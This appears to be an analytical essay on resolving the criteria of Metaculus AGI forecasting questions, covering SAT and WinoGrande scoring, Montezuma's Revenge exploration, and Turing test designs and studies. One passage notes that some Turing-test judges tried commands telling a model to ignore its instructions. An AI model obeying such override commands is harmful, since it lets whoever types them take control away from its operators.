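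It is less certain that GPT-4 met the image requirement, because a score "with vision" doesn't establish that it received the whole exam, including the text of the questions, as pictures of pages. GPT-4's scores with and without vision were only ten points apart, which suggests that few marks depended on seeing the diagrams. A resolver who applied the criterion literally would still want an exam taken entirely from page images. The newest models would very likely pass the SAT, but few of their results have been published, presumably because laboratories now consider the exam too easy to be worth reporting.

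Results from different sources can also use different units. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, got 87.04% on SAT mathematics, slightly behind GPT-4 at 87.5%. GPT-4o's figure is the share of questions it answered correctly, 47 out of 54. GPT-4's appears to be its scaled score of 700 divided by the maximum of 800, which is not a share of questions or of available points, because the scale starts at 200. By the same arithmetic, the 73.75% listed for the older GPT-3.5 is a score of 590, just short of the 2016 mark. If a forecasting question set the pass mark at "87% on the SAT", the resolver would have to guess which kind of percentage to use.

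### Training data, repeated attempts and retired exams

A system may have seen an exam's questions during training. RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, contains 58% of the original Winograd schemas. Gevers and colleagues searched an early version of it for the 1,267 WinoGrande questions and found only 22, mostly in academic papers that quoted them as examples. Models trained on that text did not do significantly better on those 22.

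Scores fell when researchers reworded the test questions. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, dropped from 78% to 70% on WinoGrande and from 88% to 66% on a sample of the original Winograd schemas. The researchers also changed how they scored the answers, which may explain part of the drop, and they did not test the leading models of 2025. The criterion never defines "robust", but the writer of a forecasting question could give it a practical meaning by requiring a system to pass on both the published questions and a fresh paraphrase.

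The SAT criterion once limited how many SAT exams a system could have in its training data, but Metaculus later deleted the limit. Such a rule is hard to enforce because outsiders usually can't search a company's training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported one score for the whole exam and another that left out questions that appeared in the training data. Reporting both scores is more useful to a resolver, though it still depends on the developer's honesty.

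The language criterion accepts WinoGrande "or comparable data set for which human performance is at 90+%". The question can therefore still be resolved if WinoGrande becomes unavailable, but the wording also lets the resolver choose the test. Researchers have reported human scores from 86.5% to 96.5% on the original Winograd set, so whether it qualifies depends on which study the resolver trusts.

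A replacement test could also be too small. In 2015, Davis wrote 60 schemas that he has never published, and a secret set like this would solve the problem of training data. But a system with a true accuracy of 88%, slightly too low to pass, would have about a 40% chance of scoring 90% or more on 60 questions by luck. On WinoGrande's 1,767 questions, the chance would be less than 1%. Even 100 questions are too few to separate 88% from 90%, though Kocijan and colleagues rightly say that 100 are plenty to tell a system that guesses from one that scores 95%.

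Neither criterion limits the number of attempts. With five independent tries at the 60 questions, the same system would have a more than 90% chance of passing at least once. Real models often repeat their mistakes, so extra tries would help them less. A question's author can remove most of the advantage by using the average score of several runs, or by counting only a run that the testers announced in advance.

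Exams also go out of use. The College Board has replaced the paper SAT with a digital one, so there are no new pages to photograph. The 2020 question can still use the old papers, but these have been circulating for years, so a new model is more likely to have been trained on them. Switching to the digital exam would provide new questions, but would test AI systems on a different exam from the one forecasters agreed to.

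## Setting a test of learning from a video game

The fourth test in the 2020 weak AGI question measures how quickly an AI system can learn something new, while the language and mathematics tests measure what it can already do. The system has to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game about an explorer hunting for treasure in a pyramid, and find all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played through three levels of the game, but it is doubtful that the run met every part of the criterion.

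### Why the game is hard to learn

Programs that learn Atari games mostly use reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that led to a higher score. Carlson (2026) notes in *TopoExplore* that DeepMind's program DQN did well on many Atari games this way in 2015 but scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The game gives such a program very little to learn from. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that a player must get hundreds of actions right between one reward and the next. Suppose a stretch needed only ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A program pressing buttons at random would get through about once in a million tries, and until then its score would stay the same whatever it did.

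Mistakes are also deadly. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes rooms full of traps and reports that most earlier programs averaged close to zero points and never saw most of the 24 rooms in the first level. People have an advantage because they already know that a skull means danger and a key probably opens a door.

Counting rooms measures exploration better than counting points does. Ecoffet and colleagues' program finished the first level in 57 of its 100 runs, and in 51 of those its highest-scoring attempt used a bug that let the character stay in the treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Using this bug would have beaten almost any points target without finding another room.

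Anthony had already asked about the game in *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), which drew 90 forecasters. Their last estimate was June 2019. When the weak AGI question opened in January 2020, specialist programs could already finish the first level, so most of the difficulty came from limiting playing time and requiring the same system to pass the other three tests.

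### What the wording requires

The full criterion, which Our World in Data reproduces, requires the system to learn the game "based on just visual inputs and standard controls". The limit to visual inputs rules out reading the character's position or the room number from the game's memory. The limit to standard controls presumably restricts the system to what a player can do with the Atari joystick and its single button. That would rule out saving the game before a dangerous jump and reloading it after dying, which is easy in an emulator, a program that runs old games on a modern computer.

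The limit is "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". The word "equivalent" matters because emulators can run much faster than a real console. The sensible reading is that the limit applies to time inside the game, however long the computer takes. The game draws 60 frames a second, so the budget is:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 60 frames = 21.6 million frames

Researchers count either every game frame or only the frames on which the program chooses an action, and confusing the two can change the result. To save computing time, a program usually chooses an action once every four frames and repeats it for the other three. The budget of 21.6 million game frames therefore allows 5.4 million decisions. A resolver who counted decisions as frames would give the system 400 hours of play instead of 100.

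The wording doesn't specify whether the system must visit all 24 rooms in one game or can do so over many, or how often it must succeed. It also leaves "learn" undefined. That probably seemed harmless in 2020, because the programs that played Atari games usually started with no information about them, so a limit on practice effectively limited all the information they could use.

### How earlier programs compare with the limit

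Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues built at Uber AI Labs, keeps an archive of the places it has reached in the game. It picks one, returns there, takes 100 random steps and adds any new places to the archive. This phase uses no neural network and produces a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves identically every time. In a second phase, Go-Explore trains a neural network on the best routes under small random disturbances until the network can play them reliably.

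Without information specific to the game, the first phase took an average of 640 million frames in the runs that finished level one. That is nearly 3,000 hours of play, or about 30 times the limit, though a computer with 22 processor cores completed it in less than 11 hours. Agent57, a 2020 DeepMind program that beat the human benchmark on Atari games, belongs to a family of methods that used tens of billions of frames, according to Carlson. Even ten billion frames would be more than five years of continuous play.

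Carlson's experiments, published in July 2026, came much closer. A version of Go-Explore that used knowledge of the game reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of its 50 runs. The successful runs took a median of 42 million frames, or about 194 hours. The median for all 50 runs would be higher, because the other 38% had not found every room by the limit of 60 million frames. Carlson's own variation on Go-Explore did about the same, with 60% of runs succeeding at a median of 43 million frames.

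These are raw game frames, as the criterion requires. Carlson equates the 60 million frames with 15 million program steps, at four frames per step. Dividing the median of 10.5 million steps by 60 per second, as if each step were one frame, would give 49 hours and wrongly put Go-Explore within the limit.

The 194 hours also exclude most of the walking, because Carlson's program returned to places it had already visited by restoring saved game states, which uses no frames. It could have replayed its earlier moves instead, as a player with a joystick would have to, but that is slow. In their experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues found that restoring saved states cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten. If the same factor applied to Carlson's runs, 194 hours would become more than 1,900. Carlson's program also read the character's position and room number from the game's memory,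 which violates the requirement for visual inputs.

The first announcement of Go-Explore started a debate about whether researchers should allow saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues defended them by noting that engineers often train robots in simulators, where resetting the world is harmless as long as the finished robot works outside the simulator. This is a good argument if the aim is to produce a skilled player, but it is less persuasive for a test of how quickly a system learns from experience, because reloading undoes much of the harm from a mistake.

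Programs that learned by playing did worse with similar amounts of play. Carlson tested two programs designed to seek out surprising situations, and they reached only one to three rooms in 100 million frames each. Bellemare and colleagues did better in 2016 by rewarding their program for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames.

| Program | What it achieved | Frames | Hours at 60 frames a second | Saved states |
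|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellemare and colleagues, 2016 | 15 rooms | 50 million | 231 | No |
| Go-Explore without game knowledge (Ecoffet and colleagues, 2019) | End of level one in 57% of runs | 640 million (mean of successful runs) | 2,963 | Yes |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge (Carlson, 2026) | All 24 rooms in 62% of runs | 42 million (median of successful runs) | 194 | Yes |
| Surprise-seeking programs (Carlson, 2026) | 1 to 3 rooms | 100 million | 463 | No |
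| The 2020 criterion | All 24 rooms | Under 21.6 million | Under 100 | Presumably not allowed |

The last rooms take most of the time. In Carlson's runs, Go-Explore typically found its fifth room after about one million frames, or less than five hours of play. If the criterion had required five rooms instead of 24, a simple search program could easily have met the time limit.

### The Operator trial

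In early 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking. The essay *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that Operator had already met the Atari criterion "per its original intention". Its author believed that AI had long ago passed the other three tests and that only "the most fiendishly difficult Atari game" kept the question open.

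Operator played a simple platform game instead of the Atari game. The author used another company's AI model to write the game, and considered it about as complex in the abstract as the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Operator read text on the screen almost perfectly but struggled with colours and spatial relationships, so the author made the game's objects easy for it to recognise. The game also came with written instructions.

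Operator worked out what the hazards were and how to use a grappling device that the instructions barely explained. But it got stuck on a ladder for several minutes because it could not see that it was moving upwards. The author told it that it had fallen off, asked why it kept moving left, and then explained that it should keep pressing "up" until it saw a message that it had reached the top level. It won 32 seconds later, after about ten minutes in total.

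The essay's point about intention is fair. If Anthony wanted to know whether a system could form a theory about an unfamiliar game, test it and revise it, Operator did some of that. But the criterion mentions visual inputs and controls, and the essay concedes that the visual and motor demands of the real game were far beyond Operator. The trial removed the parts that Operator could not do. A person also solved the hardest problem for it, so the result is weak evidence of how well Operator could have learned the game alone.

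### Joey Krug's run with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 Joey Krug published a video of GPT-6 Astra playing the real game through level 3, pausing often to reason. Krug doubted whether the run met the detailed terms of the Metaculus criterion. The game has three levels of 24 rooms each, and *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, counts reaching the end of level 3 as solving the game completely.

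Astra may have finished three levels without visiting every room. Carlson found that room 14, which the search programs most often discovered last, is a dead end at the edge of the map. A player heading for the exit could miss it. Astra could have gone there on any of the three levels, but the criterion leaves unclear whether a room first entered on level 2 counts toward the set for level 1. The tester could log which rooms Astra entered by reading room numbers from the game's memory. This wouldn't break the rule on visual inputs as long as Astra never saw the log.

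Whether the run followed the rules on inputs and controls depends on Krug's harness. A harness that sent only screenshots and returned only joystick movements would comply, apart from the pauses, but one that also supplied the character's coordinates would not. Such help is common. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes a run that month by another enthusiast, CozyBlaze, in which Astra received the player's position as well as screenshots of *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game. CozyBlaze warned against treating that run as a benchmark.

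Paused time probably doesn't count towards the 100 hours, because the limit is on the equivalent of real-time play and the game draws no new frames while it is paused. Counting the computer's running time instead would oddly reduce Go-Explore's 3,000 hours of play to 11. Research emulators also normally wait as long as a program needs to choose its next action, so the learning programs that Anthony had in mind in 2020 already played with such pauses.

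But pausing can make the game easier. The original Atari console has no pause button, so a person has a fraction of a second to decide when to jump over a rolling skull. Astra could stop, study the picture and plan the jump. A strict resolver could say that pausing is not a standard control. A more lenient one could say that the clause is about what the system can do to the character, and that slow thinking is a property of the model. The lenient reading seems better because it treats Astra like the older programs, but it means the run did not test whether Astra could react as quickly as a person.

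On this reading, Astra very likely stayed within the time limit. The *Portal* run took about 24 hours, but Astra was playing for only roughly two of them. At the same ratio, it would have played for only about 56 hours even if Krug had run one copy without stopping from 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, until the end of the month. This estimate excludes any hours Astra spent on *Montezuma's Revenge* during training, which should also count and could be enormous if OpenAI used the game to train the model.

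### Does knowledge from training count as learning?

Astra could have known a lot about *Montezuma's Revenge* before playing it. People have been writing guides to the game for decades, and researchers have published maps of it. A model that has read them might know where the keys are before using any of its 100 hours.

A lenient resolver could point out that people read guides too, and that the criterion doesn't forbid them. The original mathematics criterion limited training data to fewer than ten SAT exams, so Anthony had considered the problem and still set no such limit for the game. Following a route also takes much more than knowing it. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, makes this argument about NetHack, a complicated dungeon game whose rules models could explain well but then failed to apply. Kenny had watched models struggle with the game in January 2026. In September, Astra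 won on its third attempt, with access to reference material that included the game's source code.

The opposing argument is that the word "learn" must add a requirement. Without it, the criterion would require only that a system explore 24 rooms, and the limit on practice would have no purpose. A model that finished the game on its first attempt, using a map from its training data, would have shown knowledge and skill but no learning during play.

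An older version of this dispute concerns the program in OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), which scored 74,500 points after training on one recording of a person playing. The program learned, because its play improved with practice. But it never had to find the route, because the person had done the exploring and the program started its practice from selected moments in the recording.

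The criterion's wording probably allows prior knowledge, because no clause excludes it. Prior knowledge fits the test's purpose much less well, since the test was supposed to show how a system copes with something new. Krug's run is therefore strong evidence that Astra can play the game and much weaker evidence that it can learn such a game from scratch. The missing room count is the more practical obstacle to accepting the run, and whoever rules on the question could ask Krug for it.

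### Time, pausing, prior knowledge and tools

The first problem in any test of learning, whether it uses a game, a language or a job, is deciding whose time to count. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four copies of a Google model finished Minecraft in 27 hours and 14 minutes. That is well under a 100-hour limit if the team is timed as one player, but the four copies played for a combined 109 hours. They also shared what they learned, so each benefited from the others' experience. A test that limits practice should count the hours of every copy, including abandoned attempts. Otherwise, a developer could run a thousand copies for an hour each and still meet the limit.

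A test needs a rule on whether the game pauses while the model thinks, separate from the limit on practice. If the test allows unlimited thinking, a turn-based game would be fairer because human players can also stop to think. If speed is part of the ability being tested, the game should keep running while the model thinks. In either case, testers should report both game time and real time, as the *Portal* figures do, because taking 24 hours to play two hours of a game is a very different performance from playing it in two.

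Prior knowledge is harder to control, and a shorter time limit can make the problem worse by favouring systems that have less to learn. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes, or about 108,000 frames. A program that starts with no knowledge would have almost no time to explore, while a model that has memorised a map could go straight to the keys.

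A better protection is to use a game that nobody has written about, such as one that the testers finish after the model's training ends and keep private. They could also rearrange the rooms of an old game and change what the objects do. Testers should then record the first attempt as well as the last, because the improvement between them shows how much the model learned. The model can learn without being changed itself if the harness lets it keep notes. The standard harness in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for example, lets the model do this.

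Finally, the test's author has to decide which tools the system may use. The *Minecraft* agents wrote 2,783 programs that operated their characters through a software library instead of the game's ordinary controls, and died 605 times while finding out what worked. In the *NetHack* run, Astra wrote its own harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read the code. Learning a game by programming something to play it is a different ability from learning to play with a joystick, though an employer might value it more, and a result from one set-up should not count as a pass in the other. If the criterion listed the permitted inputs, controls, notes and reference material, a resolver could check a run like Krug's against the list.

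## Testing conversation in text, images and voice

The conversation test in the 2020 weak AGI question requires a system to "reliably" pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner ...". In a 2025 study, judges who chatted by text with both an AI model and a person picked the model as the human 73% of the time. This result probably doesn't meet the criterion, because the chats lasted five minutes and the judges were members of the public.

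### The Loebner Silver Prize

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and then decides which is which. The test is whether judges go wrong as often with a machine as they do in a parlour game where a man pretends to be a woman. Turing also wrote that after five minutes, judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. As *Who are you?* (2026) notes, this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, although people often treat it as the pass mark.

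Turing left so much open that "a Turing test" can mean anything from a two-minute chat to a day of questioning. The Metaculus criterion narrowed this down by naming the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an essay about the criterion, reconstructs the 2018 final from archived pages. Four judges, four programs and four humans took part in four rounds. In each round, a judge spent 25 minutes exchanging instant messages with one program and one human. Each program therefore faced 100 minutes of questioning, and would win the silver medal if it fooled half the judges. None of them did, and the best program, Mitsuku, took the bronze.

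Programs qualified for the final by answering 20 fixed questions, a much easier test. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) shows that one entrant, Aidan, replied "really, tell me more" when asked for consent to record the conversation, and scored zero. The essay's author thought a suitably trained GPT-4 could probably pass for human on such a list. In the final, though, a judge who noticed a weak answer could keep pressing on the same point, so the author considered this the hardest of the four weak AGI tests.

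The silver medal rule varied between years. Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, a judge's account of an earlier final, gives the threshold as three of four judges. The BBC (2015) reported that fooling half the judges at that year's final would win a program a $100,000 grand prize and end the competition. The criterion doesn't specify which year's rule applies. The organisers have since discontinued the contest, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved Ambiguous.

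The criterion also doesn't specify who the judges should be. The organisers of the first contest recruited judges through a newspaper advertisement, wanted people with no special expertise in computer science, and restricted the topics to give the programs a chance. Metaculus' administrators chose a stricter reading after seeing in old transcripts that judges tried Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles used in the language criterion. They concluded that the question calls for "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". The later finals fit this description fairly well. The panel described in *Who's there?* included two computer scientists, though also the television presenter James May.

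### How often a perfect imitator would fail

Imagine a program that nobody can distinguish from a person. Each judge has to guess, so each has a 50% chance of choosing the program as the human. With four judges there are 16 equally likely sets of guesses. The program fools exactly two judges in six of them, three judges in four, and all four judges in one:

chance of fooling at least two judges = (6 + 4 + 1) / 16 = 11/16, or about 69%

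A perfect imitator would therefore miss the silver medal about 31% of the time, or 69% of the time under the older rule of three judges out of four.

Adding judges does not solve the problem if the pass mark stays at 50%. With more judges, a perfect imitator's score will usually be closer to 50%, but the program will still fall just short almost as often as it passes. The pass mark has to be lower than a perfect imitator's expected score. The table compares a perfect imitator with a weaker program that fools each judge 30% of the time.

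| Number of judges | Perfect imitator passes if it must fool half | Perfect imitator passes if it must fool 40% | Weaker program passes if it must fool 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 69% | 35% |
| 20 | 59% | 87% | 23% |
| 100 | 54% | 98% | 2% |

With four judges the two pass marks are the same, since fooling at least 40% of four people requires fooling two. A panel that small can't separate the programs well under any rule. With 100 judges and a 40% mark, the test gives the right result for both programs 98% of the time.

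Repeating the four-judge contest helps only if the rules specify how to combine the results. A perfect imitator has a 15% chance of winning all five contests in a series, so "reliably" can't sensibly mean that a system never fails. But requiring only one win is too weak, because the weaker program has an 88% chance of winning at least one of the five. If a system must win at least three of the five, the perfect imitator passes 82% of the time and the weaker program 23%.

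"Reliably" is therefore most useful if it means that, over many judgements, people choose the system as the human nearly as often as they choose a real person. A question could require a rate of at least 40% over 100 judgements, in a trial that the testers announce beforehand. The judgements should also come from many people. If four judges gave 25 verdicts each, one who found a trick for exposing the system could account for a quarter of the result.

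### GPT-4.5 in five-minute chats

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a test large enough to estimate such a rate. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had beaten the human participants. They published a fuller account in a journal, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

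Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge saw two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and had up to five minutes to question both. They analysed just over 1,000 games. A typical game contained only eight messages.

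The researchers gave some of the models a detailed prompt to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier exploratory study. Other models received a shorter prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave them recent news and details of the game. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

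| System | Share of games in which the judge picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without the persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's result. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the pass, because every program needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass, but people had worked out in advance which character would be convincing. Bergen told the university's news office that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so (UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*).

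A score of 73% is also strange for a test of whether people can tell a machine from a person. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a high-quality Turing test, pointed out that the judges would have done better by tossing a coin. They evidently detected some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who learned that the slangy introvert was usually the machine could reverse the guess and be right most of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some real people also seem more human than others, so a successful system may be at the convincing end of that range. A forecasting question should specify whether a score well above 50% counts as a pass. It probably should, as long as the judges get enough practice to notice a persona that always behaves the same way.

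A small panel is risky. If ELIZA kept its 23% success rate against four independent judges, it would also have about a 23% chance of fooling at least two of them and taking the silver medal. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic and they didn't expect an AI system to behave that way, so its success was not due only to gullibility.

### Does the result meet the criterion?

GPT-4.5 easily exceeded the Loebner pass mark over 254 games, all played in text like the Loebner finals. A lenient resolver could also point out that the criterion requires a test "of the type" used for the silver medal, not an exact copy. On that reading, a system reliably passed in 2025.

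The games were easier for a model than a Loebner final. They lasted five minutes, a fifth of a Loebner round, and most judges didn't press the models very hard. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The few judges who typed nonsense, or tried commands such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, were right more often than others. Under the administrators' reading, the study does not satisfy the criterion, though it is strong evidence that GPT-4.5 could pass an easier test.

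Jones and Bergen partly answered the objection about length with a 15-minute version of the test in their 2026 article. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the same persona to GPT-5. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, had to use the full time and exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the shorter test. They picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its 150 games and Llama in 56% of its 151, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Participants were therefore better at identifying a weak program in the longer test, but they still couldn't reliably identify the stronger ones. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had in the shorter test, but both the model and the length had changed, so the result doesn't show how much the extra time would have lowered GPT-4.5's score.

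It is less clear whether informed judges would do better. In both versions, people who reported knowing more about language models were no more accurate than anyone else. But using chatbots every day doesn't give an ordinary participant a researcher's knowledge of how they fail. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post about *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* thought the conditions had been too easy and reported finding the human with two questions. One success is weak evidence, though. *Who are you?* reports that in an online game with two-minute chats and over 1.5 million players, people were right in only 60% of their games against a bot. Jones and Bergen call for tests lasting an hour or more and for judges with expertise in AI or psychology.

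Nobody appears to have published a test with both features by early December 2026. Some researchers have changed the Turing test in other ways. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a test that mixes several people with several AI systems, partly because the traditional test is hard to standardise. *Who are you?* examines whether a model can imitate a particular person. Fooling that person's friends could depend on biographical details that have little to do with broad ability.

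Before the GPT-4.5 result, forecasters were divided about whether AI would meet the Loebner standard. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 participants and a combined forecast of 60% when it closed to forecasts. Forecasters were presumably uncertain both about what AI could do and about which test would count.

### Adding images and audio files

The stronger AGI question includes a two-hour conversation in which participants "can send text, images, and audio files", as they would in a messaging app, according to the copy of the question in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The judges must ask difficult questions that favour the human participants.

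Images and recordings give a judge many more ways to expose the machine. The judge might send a photograph of a crowded kitchen and ask what the cook has forgotten, or a recording of two people talking and ask which one is annoyed. Because every participant can send files, the judge might also ask for one in return, such as a photograph of a hand holding a spoon or a recording of someone humming a tune the judge has just sent. A person with a phone can do that in seconds. The machine has to understand the request, produce a convincing file and keep it consistent with everything it has already sent, so a second photograph of the spoon from another angle should show the same scratches.

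However, the wording allows participants to send images and audio without requiring them to. Two hours of typed conversation might literally satisfy the criterion, as long as the messaging app allowed attachments. A question's author could prevent this by requiring every judge to send at least one image and one recording, and to ask for at least one of each in return. The rules would also have to protect human participants who don't want to send pictures of their homes. Testers could give them a room and a set of ordinary objects to photograph, and tell the judges what those objects are.

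The stronger question also accepts "a single demonstration" if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed. This avoids an argument over what "reliably" means but makes luck more important, since a developer could run ten private tests and publish the best one. The criterion has no pass mark, so the administrators would have to judge how many people the system must fool.

### Longer tests with stricter rules

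Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who has written several Metaculus questions about AI, tried to specify the judges more carefully in the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means that the system communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that every judge, and every human the judges compare with the system, has an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to expose the system and the other humans do their best to prove they are human. The test may use any media that allow communication in natural language, so a text-only test would qualify.

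Under Barnett's pass rule, at least half the judges must rate the system as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans, this means ranking it above at least one of them. The rule mostly removes the risk that a perfect imitator fails by chance. A judge guessing at random among the six participants would pick the imitator as the machine only one time in six, so with four judges it would pass about 98% of the time. But the rule is also generous to weaker systems. If each of four judges had a 60% chance of correctly picking the machine, the system would still pass about 52% of the time. The test's difficulty comes from its judges and its length, and carelessly chosen judges would make it easy.

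The oldest of these tests comes from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a machine to pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who does not. Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in total. Kapor's essay, *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), stresses that the judges and interviewees communicate only by text.

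The computer has to pass in two ways. At least two judges must declare it human, and it must also do well when the judges rank the four participants from 1, the least human, to 4. Its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans. This ranking rule is harder than it looks. If the judges ranked everyone at random, the computer's median would be 3 or 4 half the time, and it would then always pass. With a median of 2 it passes only when two of the humans have done equally badly or worse, which adds 1/16. With a median of 1 it always fails:

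chance of passing = 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, or about 56%

If each judge also declares the lowest-ranked participant to be the machine, any computer that passes the ranking rule also passes the other one. A perfect imitator would therefore fail 44% of trials, more often than it would have in the 2018 Loebner final, despite twenty-four hours of interviews. The rules call for at least three trials but don't specify how to combine them. The imitator's chance of passing would be 92% if it needed one success, 59% if it needed two out of three, and 18% if it needed all three. A committee with a member chosen by each side has to write the detailed procedures, and it should decide how to combine the trials before anyone runs the test.

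| Test | Length | Judges | Media | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner final, 2018 | 25 minutes for each judge with one program and one human | Four, reasonably well informed according to Metaculus | Text | Fool half the judges |
| GPT-4.5 study, 2025 | Up to 5 minutes with both participants | Undergraduates and paid online participants | Text | Judges do no better than chance at finding the human |
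| GPT-5 version, 2026 | 15 minutes with both participants | Paid online participants | Text | Same |
| Stronger AGI question | Two hours | People instructed to ask difficult questions | Text, images and audio files | Not stated; one well-designed demonstration is enough |
| Barnett's question | At least two hours | Experts in AI and its failures | Any, including text alone | Half the judges rate the system above 20% of the humans |
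| Kurzweil and Kapor's bet | Two hours for each judge with each participant | Three, chosen by a committee | Text | Two judges declare it human, and it matches or beats two of three humans in the rankings |

Forecasters have treated Barnett's test as harder than the one in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet. In October 2025, forecasters on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the bet's test before 2030. The median forecast date for Barnett's test was 10 May 2029, which implies a chance not far above 50% by the same deadline. The requirement for expert judges probably explains some of the gap, though different people made the two forecasts.

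Kurzweil rejected an easy win in his $20,000 bet in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was reported to have passed a Turing test. He found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and did not treat the result as relevant to the bet. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

### Audio files are not live speech

A system that exchanges audio files can receive the whole recording before it starts to answer. It can transcribe it, write a reply and convert the reply to speech, and the judge hears only the finished file. In a phone call, the system has to reply within a fraction of a second, stop when the other person interrupts, and detect from someone's tone that "fine" means the opposite.

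Rob Toews, an investor who writes about AI for Forbes, predicted at the end of 2024 that an AI system would pass a "Turing test for speech" during 2025. He considered the text version solved. For speech, he wanted a system that people could not distinguish from a human speaker. The remaining obstacles he listed were delays before replies, interruptions, long conversations, and the emotion in a voice. Traders on Manifold at one point gave the prediction a 76% chance of coming true.

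Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* resolved NO in December 2025. Its creator had promised to follow Toews' own verdict, even if other people disagreed. Toews reviewed his 2025 predictions in Toews (2025), *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. The resolution therefore depended on one well-informed person's judgement. The market did not require anyone to run a test, and Toews had not specified a number of judges, a length or a pass mark.

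Experimental evidence also supports this. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that respond to speech with speech, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Volunteers talked with them in a recording studio, usually for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. Another 397 people then listened to the recordings in an online game and decided whether one of the speakers was human or a machine. They judged the systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese.

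The systems failed even though the researchers had made the task easier by evening out the pauses between speakers and discarding many human conversations that contained interruptions, because the systems couldn't interrupt naturally. The listeners also couldn't ask questions of their own. They identified the machines mostly by their delivery. The systems stayed on topic and kept track of what the other speaker had said, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or took an audible breath.

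Li and colleagues also used software to turn written scripts into recorded dialogues. Listeners judged these to be human more often than most of the live systems, but less often than real conversations. This is direct evidence that producing a convincing audio file is easier than holding a convincing spoken conversation. A system could pass the stronger AGI question's test and still sound like a machine in a live phone call. The voice systems in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

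A question based on this kind of test should set the pass mark relative to the human score. Li and colleagues used 50%, which is the chance rate when a judge must choose between a person and a machine. But their listeners heard one conversation at a time and could call every speaker human. A perfect imitator would therefore score the same as real people, who scored 87% in English, and a system that scored 55% would still be easy to distinguish from them.

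The experiment also somewhat supports the Metaculus administrators' preference for informed judges. Listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those least familiar. Jones and Bergen found no such difference in text, so the advantage may depend on hearing the voice.

### Passing requires a machine to pretend

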